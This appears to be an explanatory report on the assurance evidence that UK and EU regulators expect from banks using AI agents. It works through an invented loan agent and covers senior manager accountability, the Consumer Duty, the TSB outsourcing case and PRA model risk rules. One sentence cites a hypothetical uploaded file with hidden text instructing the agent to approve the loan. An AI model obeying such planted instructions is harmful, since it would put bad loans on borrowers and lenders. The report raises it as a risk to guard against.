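# What evidence financial and data protection regulators will accept about AI agents in use

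## What does a regulator want to know about an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools to act, for example by changing a customer's record or making a payment. Banks, insurers and payment firms have begun to use agents, and in the UK they do so under rules that predate them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, plans no extra regulations for AI and intends to rely on its existing frameworks. The European Union has a general AI Act, but most of the rules its financial and data protection authorities enforce are also older than agents. A firm therefore has to show that its agent satisfies rules written for employees, statistical models and ordinary computer systems. Anything it can use to show this, such as test results, logs, audits or the minutes of a managers'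 meeting, is assurance evidence.

### What sets an agent apart

UK regulators have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the FCA and three other UK regulators work together, offers a practical test in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). An agent plans and acts in a loop, using the information it finds and often calling on other software, until it has finished a task. Looking up information is not enough to make a system an agent, since many AI assistants can search the web.

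By contrast, the credit-scoring models that lenders have used for decades take a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as income and missed payments, and return a number. Staff chose those facts, and the same facts give the same number until someone rebuilds the model. A chatbot is less constrained, but it returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent chooses each step based on the last one, and each step may change something in the world. If it misreads a payslip at step six, every later step relies on that mistake.

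Agents also vary from run to run. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) points out that AI models may answer similar questions differently when the prompt, context or settings change. This is tolerable in drafting, but much harder to defend where a firm has to treat customers consistently and may need to show why one of them got a different answer.

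A regulator also wants to know about the supplier of the agent's model. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of industry respondents said they ran internal workflows on AI models from outside providers. Suppliers update their models and retire old versions, so a bank that tested its agent in March may be running a different agent in September without having changed its own code.

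### The loan agent

An invented case makes the regulators' demands easier to compare. A banking group owns one bank in the UK and one in a euro-area country. Both use the same AI agent, the loan agent, to decide applications for personal loans of up to 5,000 pounds or euros. It runs on a language model that the group buys from a supplier. Together, the banks receive 20,000 applications a month, and the agent takes about 30 steps to process each one. These include reading the form, checking identity, fetching the credit file, going through bank statements, asking for missing documents, working out what the applicant can afford, deciding, recording the decision and writing to the applicant. In most cases, no employee looks at the application before the agent sends its decision.

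That makes 600,000 steps a month. Suppose each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent. The chance that all 30 steps in an application are right is then 0.999^30, or about 97%, so roughly 590 applications a month would have at least one wrong step. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors tend to cluster and many of them would not change the decision. Nobody at either bank could read all 600,000 steps, so much of the evidence will have to come from samples, automated checks and logs.

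### How much the agent does alone

How worried a regulator should be depends partly on what remains for people to do. Mills sets out an autonomy spectrum of five human roles, with examples from inside financial firms:

1. Operator: an analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a customer's identity-check file.
2. Collaborator: an investigator and the AI build a money-laundering case file together, testing hypotheses as they go.
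3. Consultant: the AI recommends decisions on small-business loans and underwriters guide the edge cases. (The human is the consultant here, the one the system turns to.)
4. Approver: the AI investigates suspicious activity and drafts the report to the authorities, and an analyst approves the filing.
5. Observer: the AI resolves customer service requests from start to finish, while staff review quality and complaints.

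The loan agent sits at the observer end. Mills, however, separates autonomy from automation and uses almost this case as the example. If a bank already assessed loan applications automatically, Mills argues, adding AI to the process does not change the human role. That seems half right. No employee looked at individual applications under the old scorecard either, but the people who built it had fixed in advance how it would weigh each fact. The loan agent determines some of that weighting itself on every run, so people exercise less judgement at the design stage, where the reduction is easier to miss.

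Agents of some kind are already common. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% at a more mature stage. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). The fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Fintech News, so the share is probably higher now. But the industry sample covered 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions worldwide, so the 52% is a poor guide to the UK or the EU in particular. Firms also report their own adoption in such surveys, and Mills warns that people now apply the word "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. Mills adds that most deployments remain narrow and under human oversight.

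In December 2025 the UK bank NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints, and its competitor Lloyds had announced a pilot among its employees, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). By November 2026 the FCA saw firms moving from experiments with agents to deployment, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). An agent that decides loans without human review is therefore only slightly ahead of common practice.

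### Five claims and what could support them

No regulator has published a list of evidence that it will always accept, but the requirements can be summarized as five claims that a firm should be able to support.

A regulator wants to know who is answerable for the agent. The FCA reminded firms in November 2026 that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility for AI on the regulated firm, but only 18% of industry respondents did; firms more often preferred to settle it case by case. The evidence is a document that names the manager whose area includes the loan agent, the minutes of the decision to launch it, and a record of the manager's questions and the answers received. A contract with the model supplier may settle who compensates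 whom, but it does not transfer the firm's duty to the supplier.

A regulator wants to know whether the firm has tested the agent. Evidence could include trial runs before launch, a validation report from people independent of the builders, and monitoring afterwards. Mills distinguishes strong general performance from reliability in the cases that matter most to customers. For instance, the supplier's benchmark scores are very weak evidence of whether the loan agent reads a self-employed applicant's income correctly. Test results from launch day also become out of date, because products, fraud patterns and customers' behaviour all change.

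A regulator wants to know whether somebody can reconstruct what the agent did. The main evidence is the trace, the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs, permissions and software versions in one run. According to the DRCF's summary, data protection rules already call for traceable logs. Suppose the loan agent turns down an applicant in February and the applicant complains in May. The bank needs the February trace to show what happened, because the agent may well give a different answer if it is run again, perhaps on a newer model.

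A regulator wants to know whether people can oversee the agent and contest its decisions. A chart with a box marked "human review" is weak evidence of this because, as Mills observes, oversight deteriorates when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. Better evidence would be figures on which applications went to staff, how long they spent on each, how often they overruled the agent, and what happened to the applicants who appealed.

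A regulator wants to know whether people can stop the agent. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes agents as poorly implemented if there is no way to monitor or stop their activity, in its Tech Futures report on agentic AI. A bank that uses an agent to process loan applications could provide a list of the agent's permissions and who can revoke them, the dated record of a shutdown drill, and a plan for handling applications still in the queue when the agent is stopped.

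These claims depend on one another. Without traces, the answerable manager has little evidence to give the regulator, and testers cannot find out why a run failed. The evidence for each claim also varies in strength. A regulator handling a complaint will care more about a trace or a timed drill, which shows what happened, than about a policy document, which shows only what the bank intended.

### Who asks

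The two banks answer to different authorities, and each authority looks at the loan agent for its own reasons.

| Authority | Remit | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FCA (UK) | Treatment of customers and conduct of markets; financial soundness of the firms the PRA does not supervise | Makes rules, authorises firms, orders independent reviews, restricts business, fines firms and individuals |
| Prudential Regulation Authority, PRA (UK, part of the Bank of England) | Safety and soundness of banks, building societies, insurers and the largest investment firms | Makes rules, approves some capital models, orders independent reviews, restricts business, fines |
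| Bank of England, through its Financial Policy Committee | Risks to the financial system as a whole | Analyses, recommends, and directs the FCA and PRA on a limited set of measures |
| Information Commission (UK, formerly the ICO) | Use of personal data in every sector | Demands information, compels interviews, orders processing to stop, fines |
| National data protection authorities (EU) | The same, in each member state | Investigate, order processing to stop, fine |
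| European Data Protection Board | Consistent use of EU data protection law | Issues guidelines, settles disputes between national authorities with binding decisions |
| European Banking Authority, European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, European Securities and Markets Authority | Common standards for banks, insurers and securities markets | Issue guidelines and draft technical standards; leave most day-to-day supervision to others |
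| European Central Bank | Soundness of the largest euro-area banks | Supervises them directly, inspects, sets extra capital, fines |

If the sister bank in the euro area is large enough, it will deal with the European Central Bank. Otherwise it will deal mainly with its national supervisor, which also oversees insurers and payment firms. So regulators may ask three sets of questions about the same loan agent: whether its lending could weaken a bank, whether borrowers can afford their loans, and what the agent did with their bank statements.

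On 30 September 2026, the Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as the UK's data protection regulator under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The ICO was legally a single office-holder, while the Commission has a board that takes decisions collectively. The regulator's role and powers stayed the same at the handover, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a notice from DCMS, the government department in charge. Guidance from before that date carries the initials ICO. The Act had already given the regulator new powers to gather evidence. The ICO's *One year on* (2026) lists among them the power to compel a witness to attend an interview and to require a report from an approved person, so a bank can no longer assume that the regulator will see only the papers the bank chose to write.

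### Law, guidance and examples

A regulator's publications do not all carry the same force. Firms must follow the law, which includes Acts of Parliament, EU regulations, and the rules that the FCA and PRA make under powers from Parliament. The FCA's Consumer Duty is one of these rules. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a bank that breaches it can be fined.

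Guidance explains how the regulator reads the law or what it expects to find. A firm may take a different approach, but it should be ready to explain how that approach meets the same duty. The PRA's statement on model risk management (the testing and review that banks apply to quantitative models) is guidance of this kind. *AI in Financial Services*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, describes it as a live expectation "with enforcement bite". In the EU, banks and their supervisors must make every effort to follow the European Banking Authority's guidelines, and a supervisor that declines has to give its reasons. The Information Commission has started work on a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts must take such codes into account where they are relevant.

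Examples of good practice are weaker still. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its testing schemes. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) that the examples are meant to help firms apply the existing framework. Copying a good example gives a bank no immunity, but a bank that does what the FCA has identified as poor practice will struggle to argue that it could not have known. In late November the FCA added a page of expectations specifically about agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

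Some widely quoted documents have no force. The DRCF paper carries a notice that it does not indicate current or future policy. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) concludes that the UK's regime for holding senior managers to account still applies to AI, but the review consists of recommendations for the FCA's board to consider. A bank can learn from both documents where regulators' thinking is heading, but it cannot cite either as permission.

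### When the evidence is read

Most agents never go through inspection and approval by a regulator. The FCA authorises firms to carry on certain activities, and a bank that already has permission to lend does not have to apply again when software starts making the decisions. But Albu reports the FCA's view that some agent products will themselves need authorisation, which matters most to technology companies outside the regulated sector. Supervisors also approve certain models that banks use to calculate their capital. Data protection law also requires a firm to consult the regulator beforehand if its impact assessment, the written analysis of risks to people, leaves a high risk that the firm cannot reduce. The loan agent may well go live without facing any of these requirements.

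The regulator then asks its questions later, in a routine supervisory review, after a run of complaints, or once customers have lost money. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers were warning of supervisory and enforcement action over AI failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 financial companies. A regulator reading a bank's evidence at that stage probably knows what went wrong and wants to find out what the bank knew, and when. A test report from before the launch can help to establish this, but a report that the bank commissions after the first complaint mainly shows that it has started to look for problems.

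## Who in a UK financial firm answers for an agent, and what must they show?

After something goes wrong, a UK regulator can question a named person as well as the bank. Under the Senior Managers Regime, individuals in financial firms answer for defined areas of the business, and the FCA and the PRA can fine them or bar them from senior jobs. The regulators cannot discipline the loan agent, and they have little direct power over the company that supplies its model. Much of the pressure to produce evidence therefore falls on one manager.

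### From job description to fine

The regime has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018, and at the end of 2019 it reached most other firms that the FCA authorises. Firms that provide only payments or electronic money have so far stayed outside it. The main provisions are in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and for the loan agent they would work like this:

1. The bank asks the regulators to approve a person for a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief operations officer.
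2. With the application it sends a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business that this person will manage. The bank has to keep the statement up to date.
3. The bank breaks a rule. The likeliest one here is the FCA's requirement that a lender make a reasonable assessment of a customer's creditworthiness, including whether the customer can afford the repayments, before it agrees a loan.
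4. The regulator establishes who was responsible for that activity at the time. It then asks whether that manager took the steps one could reasonably expect of a person in the same position, either to prevent the breach or to stop it from continuing.

The regulator must prove its case, including that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, under section 66A of the Act for the FCA and section 66B for the PRA. A 2013 Act would have made managers prove that they had behaved reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. A manager who says nothing therefore does not lose automatically, but silence would be a poor strategy because the FCA can compel the bank to hand over documents and the manager to attend an interview. If the file contains no sign that the manager ever asked how the loan agent was performing, the regulator already has much of its case.

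The FCA explains how it judges whether a manager took reasonable steps in chapter 6 of its Handbook's manual on decisions and penalties. It compares the manager with a competent manager in the same role at the same time. It looks at what the manager knew or ought to have known, how carefully they weighed the information they had, whether they delegated work to suitable people and supervised it, and how they responded when a problem emerged. Judging managers by what was known at the time protects them from hindsight, but it also makes dated papers valuable. The regulators have six years from learning of the misconduct to begin proceedings, so a manager may have to defend a launch decision years later, using papers that belong to a former employer.

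The regulators can also discipline a manager for breaking their conduct rules. Under those rules, senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their area effectively, make sure it complies with regulation, delegate only to an appropriate person, and oversee that person's work.

The delegation rule fits an agent badly because the loan agent is not a person, and nobody can interview it for the job or discipline it afterwards. The manager instead delegates the running of the agent, perhaps to a head of lending operations or an engineering team. This is an inference from the rule's wording, but if it is right, a manager could not defend a bad loan by arguing that the agent had seemed competent. The defence would have to concern the people who ran the agent and the limits they set.

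It can also be unclear which manager is responsible, because neither regulator has created a senior management function for AI and the UK bank's loan agent involves at least three existing ones. The head of retail lending owns the product, the chief operations officer runs the technology, and the chief risk officer monitors the results. If the agent misread bank statements after a software change, each could plausibly argue that the missing step was a colleague's responsibility. In TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, Tamara Raoufi of the law firm remarks that "Who is responsible?" becomes harder to answer as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. The bank's best option is probably to name the head of retail lending for the agent's decisions, because a breach would most likely be a lending breach, and to record the other two managers'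 duties to that person in the same document. A regulator could still pursue all three.

### What the Consumer Duty adds

A lender can breach the Consumer Duty even if no single decision looks outrageous. The Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support retail customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Firms must also monitor the outcomes customers get, look for groups that fare worse than others, and act on what they find. At least once a year, the board must review an assessment of whether customers are getting good outcomes. The Duty does not guarantee every applicant a loan, or even a correct decision, but a bank that does not know how its customers are faring will struggle to show that it complies.

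WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) applies the Consumer Duty to several uses of AI, including assessing creditworthiness. The law firm advises firms to test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and to document the testing, the monitoring and any repairs. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* describes a similar "Consumer Duty evidence pack", which covers how the firm considered customer outcomes at design and deployment, and how it monitors and remedies poor ones. These are lawyers' readings of the rules, and a regulator could ask for more.

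Whether monitoring works can depend on how a bank breaks down its figures. Suppose the UK bank receives 10,000 of the group's 20,000 monthly applications, and 1,000 of those come from self-employed people. After a model update, the loan agent starts counting transfers from an applicant's own savings account as income. Its approval rate for the self-employed rises from 50% to 60%, so each month the bank makes 100 loans, of up to £5,000 each, that it should have refused. Across all 10,000 applicants, the approval rate rises by only one percentage point, which looks like normal monthly variation. The bank would eventually see the error in its arrears figures, but only after borrowers had started to miss payments.

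A bank needs to track results by type of applicant, because its overall approval rate alone is not useful evidence. It needs to choose those types by considering where the agent is likely to go wrong, and to record what staff did when a figure changed.

### Relying on a supplier: the TSB case

One precedent comes close to the position of a manager who buys a model. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform did not work properly. Customers could not get into their accounts, the problems affected every branch, and TSB did not return to normal until December. SABIS, an IT company in TSB's own banking group, had built the platform and ran it, relying on dozens of subcontractors. The FCA and the PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the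 time of the move, £81,620.

The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its outsourcing properly. SABIS had given assurances that it was ready to run the platform, and Abarca had not done enough to check the basis for them. TSB had also failed to reassess SABIS's ability and capacity adequately as the programme went on. The PRA made no finding of dishonesty. A manager can evidently work hard on a project, get written assurances from the supplier and still be found not to have taken reasonable steps.

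The case is a limited precedent. No tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning because Abarca settled, which cut the fine by 30%. The PRA also relied on its conduct rule about compliance, although the question of reasonable steps is much the same under either route.

This suggests (again, an inference) that a manager who buys a language model would need to question the supplier's statements about it. If the supplier announces that its new version reads financial documents more accurately, the manager would want to know which documents the supplier used, who measured the accuracy, which faults remain, and whether anybody tested it on British bank statements from people with irregular incomes. The bank can then run the new version on its own past applications. It would have to do this again for the next version, since part of the trouble at TSB was that an early judgement of the supplier became out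 of date.

SABIS was a sister company doing a bespoke job for TSB, whereas a bank that buys access to a language model is one customer among thousands and cannot inspect how the supplier trained it. A regulator would therefore probably expect the bank's manager to get less from the supplier. But the manager can still control how the bank uses the model. The bank can cap the size of loans, hold back a new version until it has run its own checks, send doubtful cases to staff, or decide not to launch. If the supplier will disclose very little, the bank has to rely more on these steps.

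Lawyers were giving similar advice before agents became common. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) lists thorough due diligence on outside AI providers as one way to reduce the risk of enforcement. The FCA has since returned to the subject in an October paper, which gave Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) its headline.

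Later cases add little. In 2025 the PRA fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, but that case concerned the bank's concentrated lending. No regulator appears to have published a case against a senior manager over an AI system, so the TSB case is the nearest guide for now.

### How much assurance is enough?

The TSB case gives managers an example of doing too little, but it doesn't establish what would be enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance senior managers should have to answer for harm that AI causes. Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) notes that the recommendation does not bind the FCA. The Committee also wanted the Treasury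 to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would bring some suppliers under direct oversight.

In evidence to the Committee, the FCA had already stood by its existing rules. According to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, it described its approach as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, and pointed to the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers Regime and the rules on operational resilience. A decent argument against AI-specific rules is that one drafted in 2024 would probably have been about chatbots, and the FCA would now be rewriting it for agents. A test of reasonable steps can stay as written, because what a competent manager does changes with the technology.

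But that flexibility puts managers at risk, because if they misjudge what is reasonable, they find out in an investigation. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins, writing in LawFuel, report that firms welcomed the FCA's stance but still found it hard to see how the framework applies in new and untested situations. The industry does not agree on a remedy. TheCityUK, a trade body, reports in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that some members would like non-binding examples of particular scenarios, including ones with complicated supply chains. Others want any clarification to address a proven problem, and fear that examples would come to be treated as rules.

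That fear has some basis. Compliance departments tend to copy whatever a regulator publishes, and a supervisor who has a worked example will naturally compare a bank with it. But the members asking for examples seem to have the better case where an agent decides about customers on its own, because without examples each bank has to guess at the standard and pay lawyers to check its guess.

The FCA launched the Mills Review, which bears on this dispute, in the week after the Committee's report and published it in July. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) places the review in the context of MPs' criticism of the regulators. Mills found the Senior Managers Regime sound in principle but under strain when people only approve or observe an AI system's work. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the review leaves the regime and the Consumer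 Duty unchanged, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

The strain arises because the familiar reasonable steps are ways of managing people, such as appointing somebody competent, setting a policy, reading the reports and asking awkward questions. They assume that the people doing the work exercise judgement and will speak up when something looks odd. When an underwriter recommends each loan, the manager can ask why. When an analyst approves 200 of an agent's drafts a day, the manager has a signature on each one but little idea how carefully the analyst checked it. With the loan agent, nobody sees most applications. The manager can act earlier, by setting the agent's limits, and later, by watching its results.

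According to Freshfields (2026), the review calls for a shift from validation at deployment towards live monitoring for drift, degradation and outliers. This means that a senior manager's approval at launch covers the agent only as it was then.

### Did the October paper answer the Committee?

Early in 2026, the FCA was already paying attention to how senior managers can fulfil their duties over AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a round-up of the regime. On 14 May it reopened a consultation platform to ask what "good" looks like in safe and responsible AI. Ropes & Gray (2026) advised firms to have evidence of how their AI governance works in practice. FOW (2026) noted in June that the FCA had already used examples of good and poor practice in other areas of supervision.

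*AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* followed on 19 October. Latham & Watkins divides it into three parts: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Mercer (2026) reports in *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* that the Consumer Duty examples deal with testing results across different groups of customers. Comparing those results would catch the loan agent's error with the self-employed. The governance examples deal with assigning responsibility, which the bank can assign to its own managers but not to its model supplier.

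According to Mercer, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in a speech on the day of publication, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. If the FCA holds firms to that, a manager will need a record of errors that staff caught before anyone was harmed, and many banks do not keep such a record for software.

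The FCA updated the paper on 1 December. A day earlier, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported that the regulator thinks agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

The Committee got its guidance before the end of the year, with a reasonable answer to the half of its request about consumer protection rules. The guidance now plainly indicates that a bank watching only average outcomes should look at outcomes for different groups. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor practices. That seems sensible, particularly as the law firm expects supervisors to look harder at AI from now on.

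In the half about assurance, the good and poor examples mark the ends of a range, and most managers fall somewhere in between. The head of retail lending may accept that monitoring is good and blind trust in a supplier is poor, but still not know whether to see the agent's results weekly or monthly, or whether an independent test of each new model version is required or just good practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings reveal little about what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's summary of his opinion in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

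The FCA could publish a worked case describing an invented lender, the papers its senior manager held and the gaps in them, and explain whether it would have taken action. Some of TheCityUK's members have asked for something close to that. The case would not need to include a threshold, which the FCA could object to because the statute ties reasonable steps to the circumstances and any published number would in effect become a rule. Until the FCA publishes such a case, the October paper answers about half of the Committee's question.

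### What the FCA expects of firms that use agents

On 24 November, five weeks after the examples, the FCA published its expectations about agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI*. Albu reports that the regulator worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The loan agent is close to the centre of that concern because it commits the bank's money and puts a customer in debt within one run.

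According to Albu, a firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and what controls it needs to manage those risks, both in real time and in stress situations.

For the loan agent, autonomy means what it can do before a person has a chance to intervene. It can lend up to £5,000 to one applicant, but the UK bank should also know how much the agent could lend in a day if it started approving everybody. At 10,000 applications a month, or about 330 a day, that would be roughly £1.65 million if each application were for the maximum. A bank that has never calculated this would struggle to claim that it understands the agent's autonomy. The bank could also set a daily ceiling well below that figure.

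The risks on the register should be particular to the agent. A tester can look for "counts transfers between an applicant's own accounts as income", and a manager can ask about it, whereas "model error" would fit almost any software. Real-time controls work during a run, such as a separate calculation that blocks a loan when the agent's income figure does not match the bank statements. Stress might be a wave of fraudulent applications, or a sudden rise in demand when a rival lender closes.

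None of this requires managers to explain how a language model works inside, which its own developers can do only in part. A head of lending can understand what the agent may do, how it tends to fail and what will catch the failure without following the mathematics. That standard seems fair, and more useful than requiring executives to take a course on neural networks. It is also harder to fake, because the answers differ between agents.

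The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents to deal with them, which raises separate questions about identity and consent. It intends to continually assess services delivered through agents, including how those services change. Albu adds that the FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, so its expectations may well become more detailed.

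### What the loan agent's manager should be able to produce

Kennedys' summary of what a firm should be able to show is a good start. It covers who owns the process, what approvals the firm obtained before deployment, what controls apply, including controls over changes, and how the firm monitors performance and escalates problems. The table adapts that list to the loan agent, though only some of the rows rest on binding rules.

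| What the manager needs to show | What to produce | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was, or was not, in their area | Statement of responsibilities in force at the time, with handover notes | Law |
| They knew what it could do alone | A short description of its permissions, loan limits, daily ceiling and the cases it sends to staff, with dates of changes | FCA expectations, November 2026 |
| They had grounds to approve the launch | The approval paper with known defects, the manager's questions, the answers and any conditions | Reasonable steps, under statute and Handbook |
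| They did not simply take the supplier's word | The supplier's claims beside the bank's own checks, repeated for each model version | Inference from the TSB case |
| They put suitable people in charge | Names, relevant experience, and the reports those people had to make | Conduct rules |
| They knew how customers fared | Approvals, arrears and complaints by type of applicant, and what the bank did about them | Consumer Duty rules |
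| They acted when something went wrong | A log of errors and near misses, with dated decisions to restrict, repair or stop | Law on breaches that continue; Rusu's speech on near misses |

The manager's own questions may be the most persuasive item here, but banks often lose them because minutes tend to record only that a committee "noted" a paper. If the head of retail lending asked in February why nobody had tested the agent on self-employed applicants, and delayed the launch by three weeks until that was done, a record of the exchange is stronger evidence than a long policy on responsible AI. For the same reason, a file with only green indicators and no objections would be rather suspicious.

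The table also leaves out documents that a bank might be tempted to add but that would do little to help it answer a question about a particular breach. Examples are a supplier's brochure, a board presentation on the future of AI and a certificate of attendance at a training day.

Suppose the model update that confuses savings with income goes live on 1 March. In one version, the manager receives approval rates by type of employment in early April and asks why the rate for the self-employed has jumped. By 15 April, all self-employed applications go to staff, and a team has begun to review the loans already made. The error has affected about 150 borrowers. In another version, the manager sees only the overall approval rate, which has moved by one percentage point, and learns of the problem at the end of August, when complaints about unaffordable repayments reach the board. By then, the error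 has affected about 600 borrowers.

In both versions, the bank has probably broken the lending rule and may owe its customers redress. The manager who acted in April has dated evidence of steps to stop the breach from continuing. The manager who found out in August may have reacted just as quickly once the complaints arrived, but would still have to explain why they accepted a report for six months that could not have shown the problem.

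## Can an agent pass the checks banks apply to models?

At a large bank, model risk managers might have caught the income error before 1 March. They keep a list of the bank's models, check each one independently of the team that built it, and watch how it performs in use. Banks have long done this for credit scorecards, which award an applicant points for each fact. The loan agent takes over a scorecard's work, so the obvious plan is to put it through the same checks.

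### What the PRA expects

The UK version of the routine is in supervisory statement SS1/23, the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. This guidance applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Many smaller banks lack that permission. The PRA suggests that they and UK branches of foreign banks may find the principles useful, but it leaves insurers and credit unions out of scope. The rest of this section assumes that the UK bank has permission, so the statement covers every model that informs its business decisions, including those it buys from suppliers.

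The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into output. Both the input and the output can be qualitative. A language model fits this definition fairly well, since it calculates which text is likely to come next. The whole agent is harder to classify because it also contains a prompt (the bank's written instructions), connections to tools such as the credit bureau's database, and ordinary code. However, the PRA expects firms to consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to complex rules that matter to business decisions. A bank can therefore reasonably treat the whole loan agent as covered by SS1/23, although the PRA wrote it before agents were common.

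Each of the five principles leaves documents behind:

| Principle | Documents it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification and classification | An inventory of models, with a risk tier for each |
| 2. Governance | A policy and a risk appetite approved by the board; a senior manager's statement of responsibilities that includes model risk; regular reports to the board |
| 3. Development, implementation and use | A statement of purpose; records of data, design choices and tests |
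| 4. Independent validation | A validation report and a list of faults to repair |
| 5. Mitigants for weak models | Records of restrictions and adjustments, with an independent review of the adjustments |

The senior manager under principle 2, often the chief risk officer, is responsible for the whole framework. The loan agent also needs a model owner, who is responsible for its monitoring and its inventory entry. The bank assesses itself against the principles at least once a year. The PRA does not routinely collect these assessments, but a bank should be able to provide them on request. A supervisor would learn much from one that listed the loan agent's known gaps.

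### Entering the agent in the inventory

A scorecard's short entry gives the product, the owner, the known limitations, the date of the last validation and the operating boundaries. The PRA defines operating boundaries as the range of the sample data that developers used to estimate the model's parameters. If the applicants in that data earned between £15,000 and £80,000, the bank knows it is extrapolating when someone on £200,000 applies.

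The bank cannot work out such a range for the loan agent, because the supplier estimated the language model's parameters from data that the bank has never seen. The agent's inputs also have no fixed form. A scorecard might take 15 fields, each with a list of permitted values, but the loan agent takes whatever applicants upload, which could be a photograph of a crumpled payslip, a bank statement in Polish or a file with hidden text instructing it to approve the loan. The bank can set a boundary by hand, for example by accepting only English-language statements from UK banks and sending everything else to staff. This helps, and a supervisor can check that the agent stays inside the boundary, but the boundary is not evidence of how well the agent performs within it.

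The entry also has to list more parts. If the prompt tells the agent to "treat regular credits as income", the agent may count transfers from savings as income, and one more sentence in the prompt might prevent this. The prompt is therefore part of the model, just as the points are part of a scorecard. So are the tools, because the agent's assessment of an applicant depends on what they return. A useful entry would give a version number for the language model, the prompt, each tool and the affordability code.

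In October 2025, the consultancy Oliver Wyman brought together heads of model risk from 10 banks and building societies. Oliver Wyman (2025) reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how banks classify, list, monitor and validate their models.

### Choosing a tier and stating the purpose

A model's tier determines how closely validators examine it. Under SS1/23, the tier depends on the model's materiality, which includes the exposure and the number of customers, and on its complexity. The loan agent is as material as the scorecard because it handles the same loans. On complexity, the PRA expects more risk from models that are hard to explain in plain terms, whose output is hard to anticipate, or whose results are hard to reproduce. All three apply to the loan agent, so it belongs in the top tier.

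Neither measure directly captures how much the agent can do before anyone steps in. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, addresses this in a framework for its examiners. It suggests that banks may classify a system by its potential consequences, how much agency they give it and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). On this view, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. A UK bank could, and probably should, add autonomy to its own tiering criteria.

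A scorecard's statement of purpose can be one sentence, such as "rank applicants by their chance of default within 12 months", with a target for how well it separates good borrowers from bad. The loan agent's 30 steps include several tasks, so one target would hide most of what could go wrong. The bank could set a target for each task. Few scorecards needed an entry for what they might do to other systems, so the bank could also borrow from the OCC's list of what a bank may document before deployment. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the list includes what the agent is not designed to do, who may invoke it, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review or suspend it.

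### Development evidence without the training data

The bank doesn't have the kind of development evidence for the loan agent's language model that it has for a scorecard. A scorecard's developers can show validators thousands of past loans with repayment records, show that the sample resembles today's applicants, and defend each variable they chose.

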